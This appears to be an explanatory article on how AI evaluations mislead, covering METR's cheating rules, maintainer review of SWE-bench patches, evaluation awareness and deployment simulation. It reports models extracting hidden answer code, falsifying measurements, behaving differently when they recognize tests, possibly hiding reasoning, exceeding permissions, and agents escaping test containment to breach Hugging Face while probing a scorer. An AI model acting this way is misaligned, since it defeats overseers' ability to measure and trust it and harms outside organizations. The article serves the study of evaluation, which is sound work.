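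Mixing harnesses can badly distort a comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large difference. Neither of Astra's scores measures how often it would complete ordinary office work. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-ended real world.

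### How should a test count cheating?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, expressed as the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

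| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This measures how well the model does the work as instructed, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

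METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Running the same tasks more often would narrow each interval but would not settle which rule to use. METR still judged that Sol's software skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models, but based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

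### Would anyone use the code?

Agents can also pass a test without cheating but produce work that a software project would not accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned because of contamination and faulty tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

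The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR counted 68% approval as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the fault.

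METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 changes, the exact 95% interval for the human approval rate is roughly 53% to 81%. The gap would be about 15 points if the rate were 53% and 30 points if it were 81%.

Automated tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR checked for this by having maintainers review changes that had failed the tests. It found valid changes for only one of 27 tasks, so leniency was the bigger problem in this sample.

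METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The gap may also help explain METR's earlier finding that open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

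### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Testing shows how a model behaves in use only if the model behaves the same way during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently because their software detected official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could have a similar effect even if no one intended it.

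Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the model's failure rate when it treats a situation as a test, and *r*<sub>0</sub> its failure rate when it does not. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real requests for tests, then

failure rate in the test = *a r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) *r*<sub>0</sub>

failure rate in use = *b r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *b*) *r*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose that *a* is 99%, *b* is 5%, *r*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1% and *r*<sub>0</sub> is 2%. The failure rate is then 0.12% in the test and 1.9% in use, about 16 times as high. A larger test would only measure the 0.12% more precisely. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are equal, the failure rate is the same in the test and in use, no matter how many tests the model recognizes. Researchers therefore need to know both how often models recognize tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

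The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The models' AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each company's model family, the newest model scored highest.

How often a language model identifies a transcript as a test depends on the question it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind some coding tasks from a benchmark, it almost never called them tests, but it did so about nine times in ten when they asked where the same transcripts came from. The results also depend on which real conversations are used for comparison. All the models judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so including many of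 them can make a model look better at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The two methods give very different figures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied both to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Some of their tests check for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions.

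| Measure of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overestimates how often it notices a test while working, because the question draws attention to the possibility. Asking can also underestimate the model's ability to recognize tests if it answers dishonestly. Reading the model's reasoning misses any recognition it does not write down. A third method is to look for differences in the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports such differences in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7 for each. However, this method requires access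 to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

Models can become more aware of being tested without any training on safety tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published evidence of this in September 2025 from the earlier training of OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) repeats the result. During a stage of training aimed only at improving the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

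### How much does recognition change behaviour?

Experiments disagree on whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its behavior. OpenAI and Apollo found that such remarks influenced how often o3 misbehaved. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to voice such thoughts and found that it misbehaved more in some test scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or deleting such remarks in the reasoning of openly available models had at most a small effect on their answers.

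These results may be compatible. If a model's remark about being tested only reports a recognition that has already affected the model, deleting the remark would change little, but altering the internal activity behind it could change a lot. The models also differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied behaviour changes in depth in just one model.

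Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. A model may behave badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In OpenAI's experiments, reasoning about oversight accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

An improvement in test results is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to hide its reasoning or misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to record measurements that exceed a limit, and might falsify them. Between the late stage of ability training and the release of o3, falsification and similar misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected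 it, but says that much less open misbehaviour in a future model could mean that the model had learned to avoid detection.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. That caution was defensible, since nobody can yet measure *r*<sub>0</sub> directly.

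### Tests that reached real organizations

A simulated workplace is supposed to be closed, so that an agent can attack a computer or delete files without harming anyone, but this containment failed several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR's own investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

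Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents show that the barrier around a test also needs testing. They do not show how often an agent would attack somebody during ordinary office work, because the models in both companies' tests were working on security tasks. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may also be less careful, and if the test has an open connection, a failure can cause real damage outside it.

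OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the company has since built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. Like any reused test, it will become less informative if developers keep adjusting their models until the models pass it.

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Repeated failures in a test are enough reason to delay a release, even without an accurate failure rate, although passing the same test would have been weak evidence that the model was safe.

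### Tests made from real conversations

To estimate failure rates, testers need tasks that resemble real use. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share showing each kind to forecast how often the new model would show it after release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

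OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the median forecast of a misbehaviour rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

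The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the other 9. Developers do not know before a release which rates will change, so they cannot use the simulation only where it works best. Its main advantage is that it can predict a change, which the simpler forecast never does.

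The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that if the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

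Deployment simulation cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A service handling ten million messages a day could have nearly 50 such failures daily. OpenAI therefore still relies on tests that deliberately look for rare, serious failures.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on real systems, and giving an unreleased model live access could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of each session, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another program then compared each real session with its simulated version and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected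 by chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the extra information. But GPT-5.4 was used both to simulate the tools and to judge the results, so a more capable model might still detect a difference.

Outside researchers do not have access to these private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.
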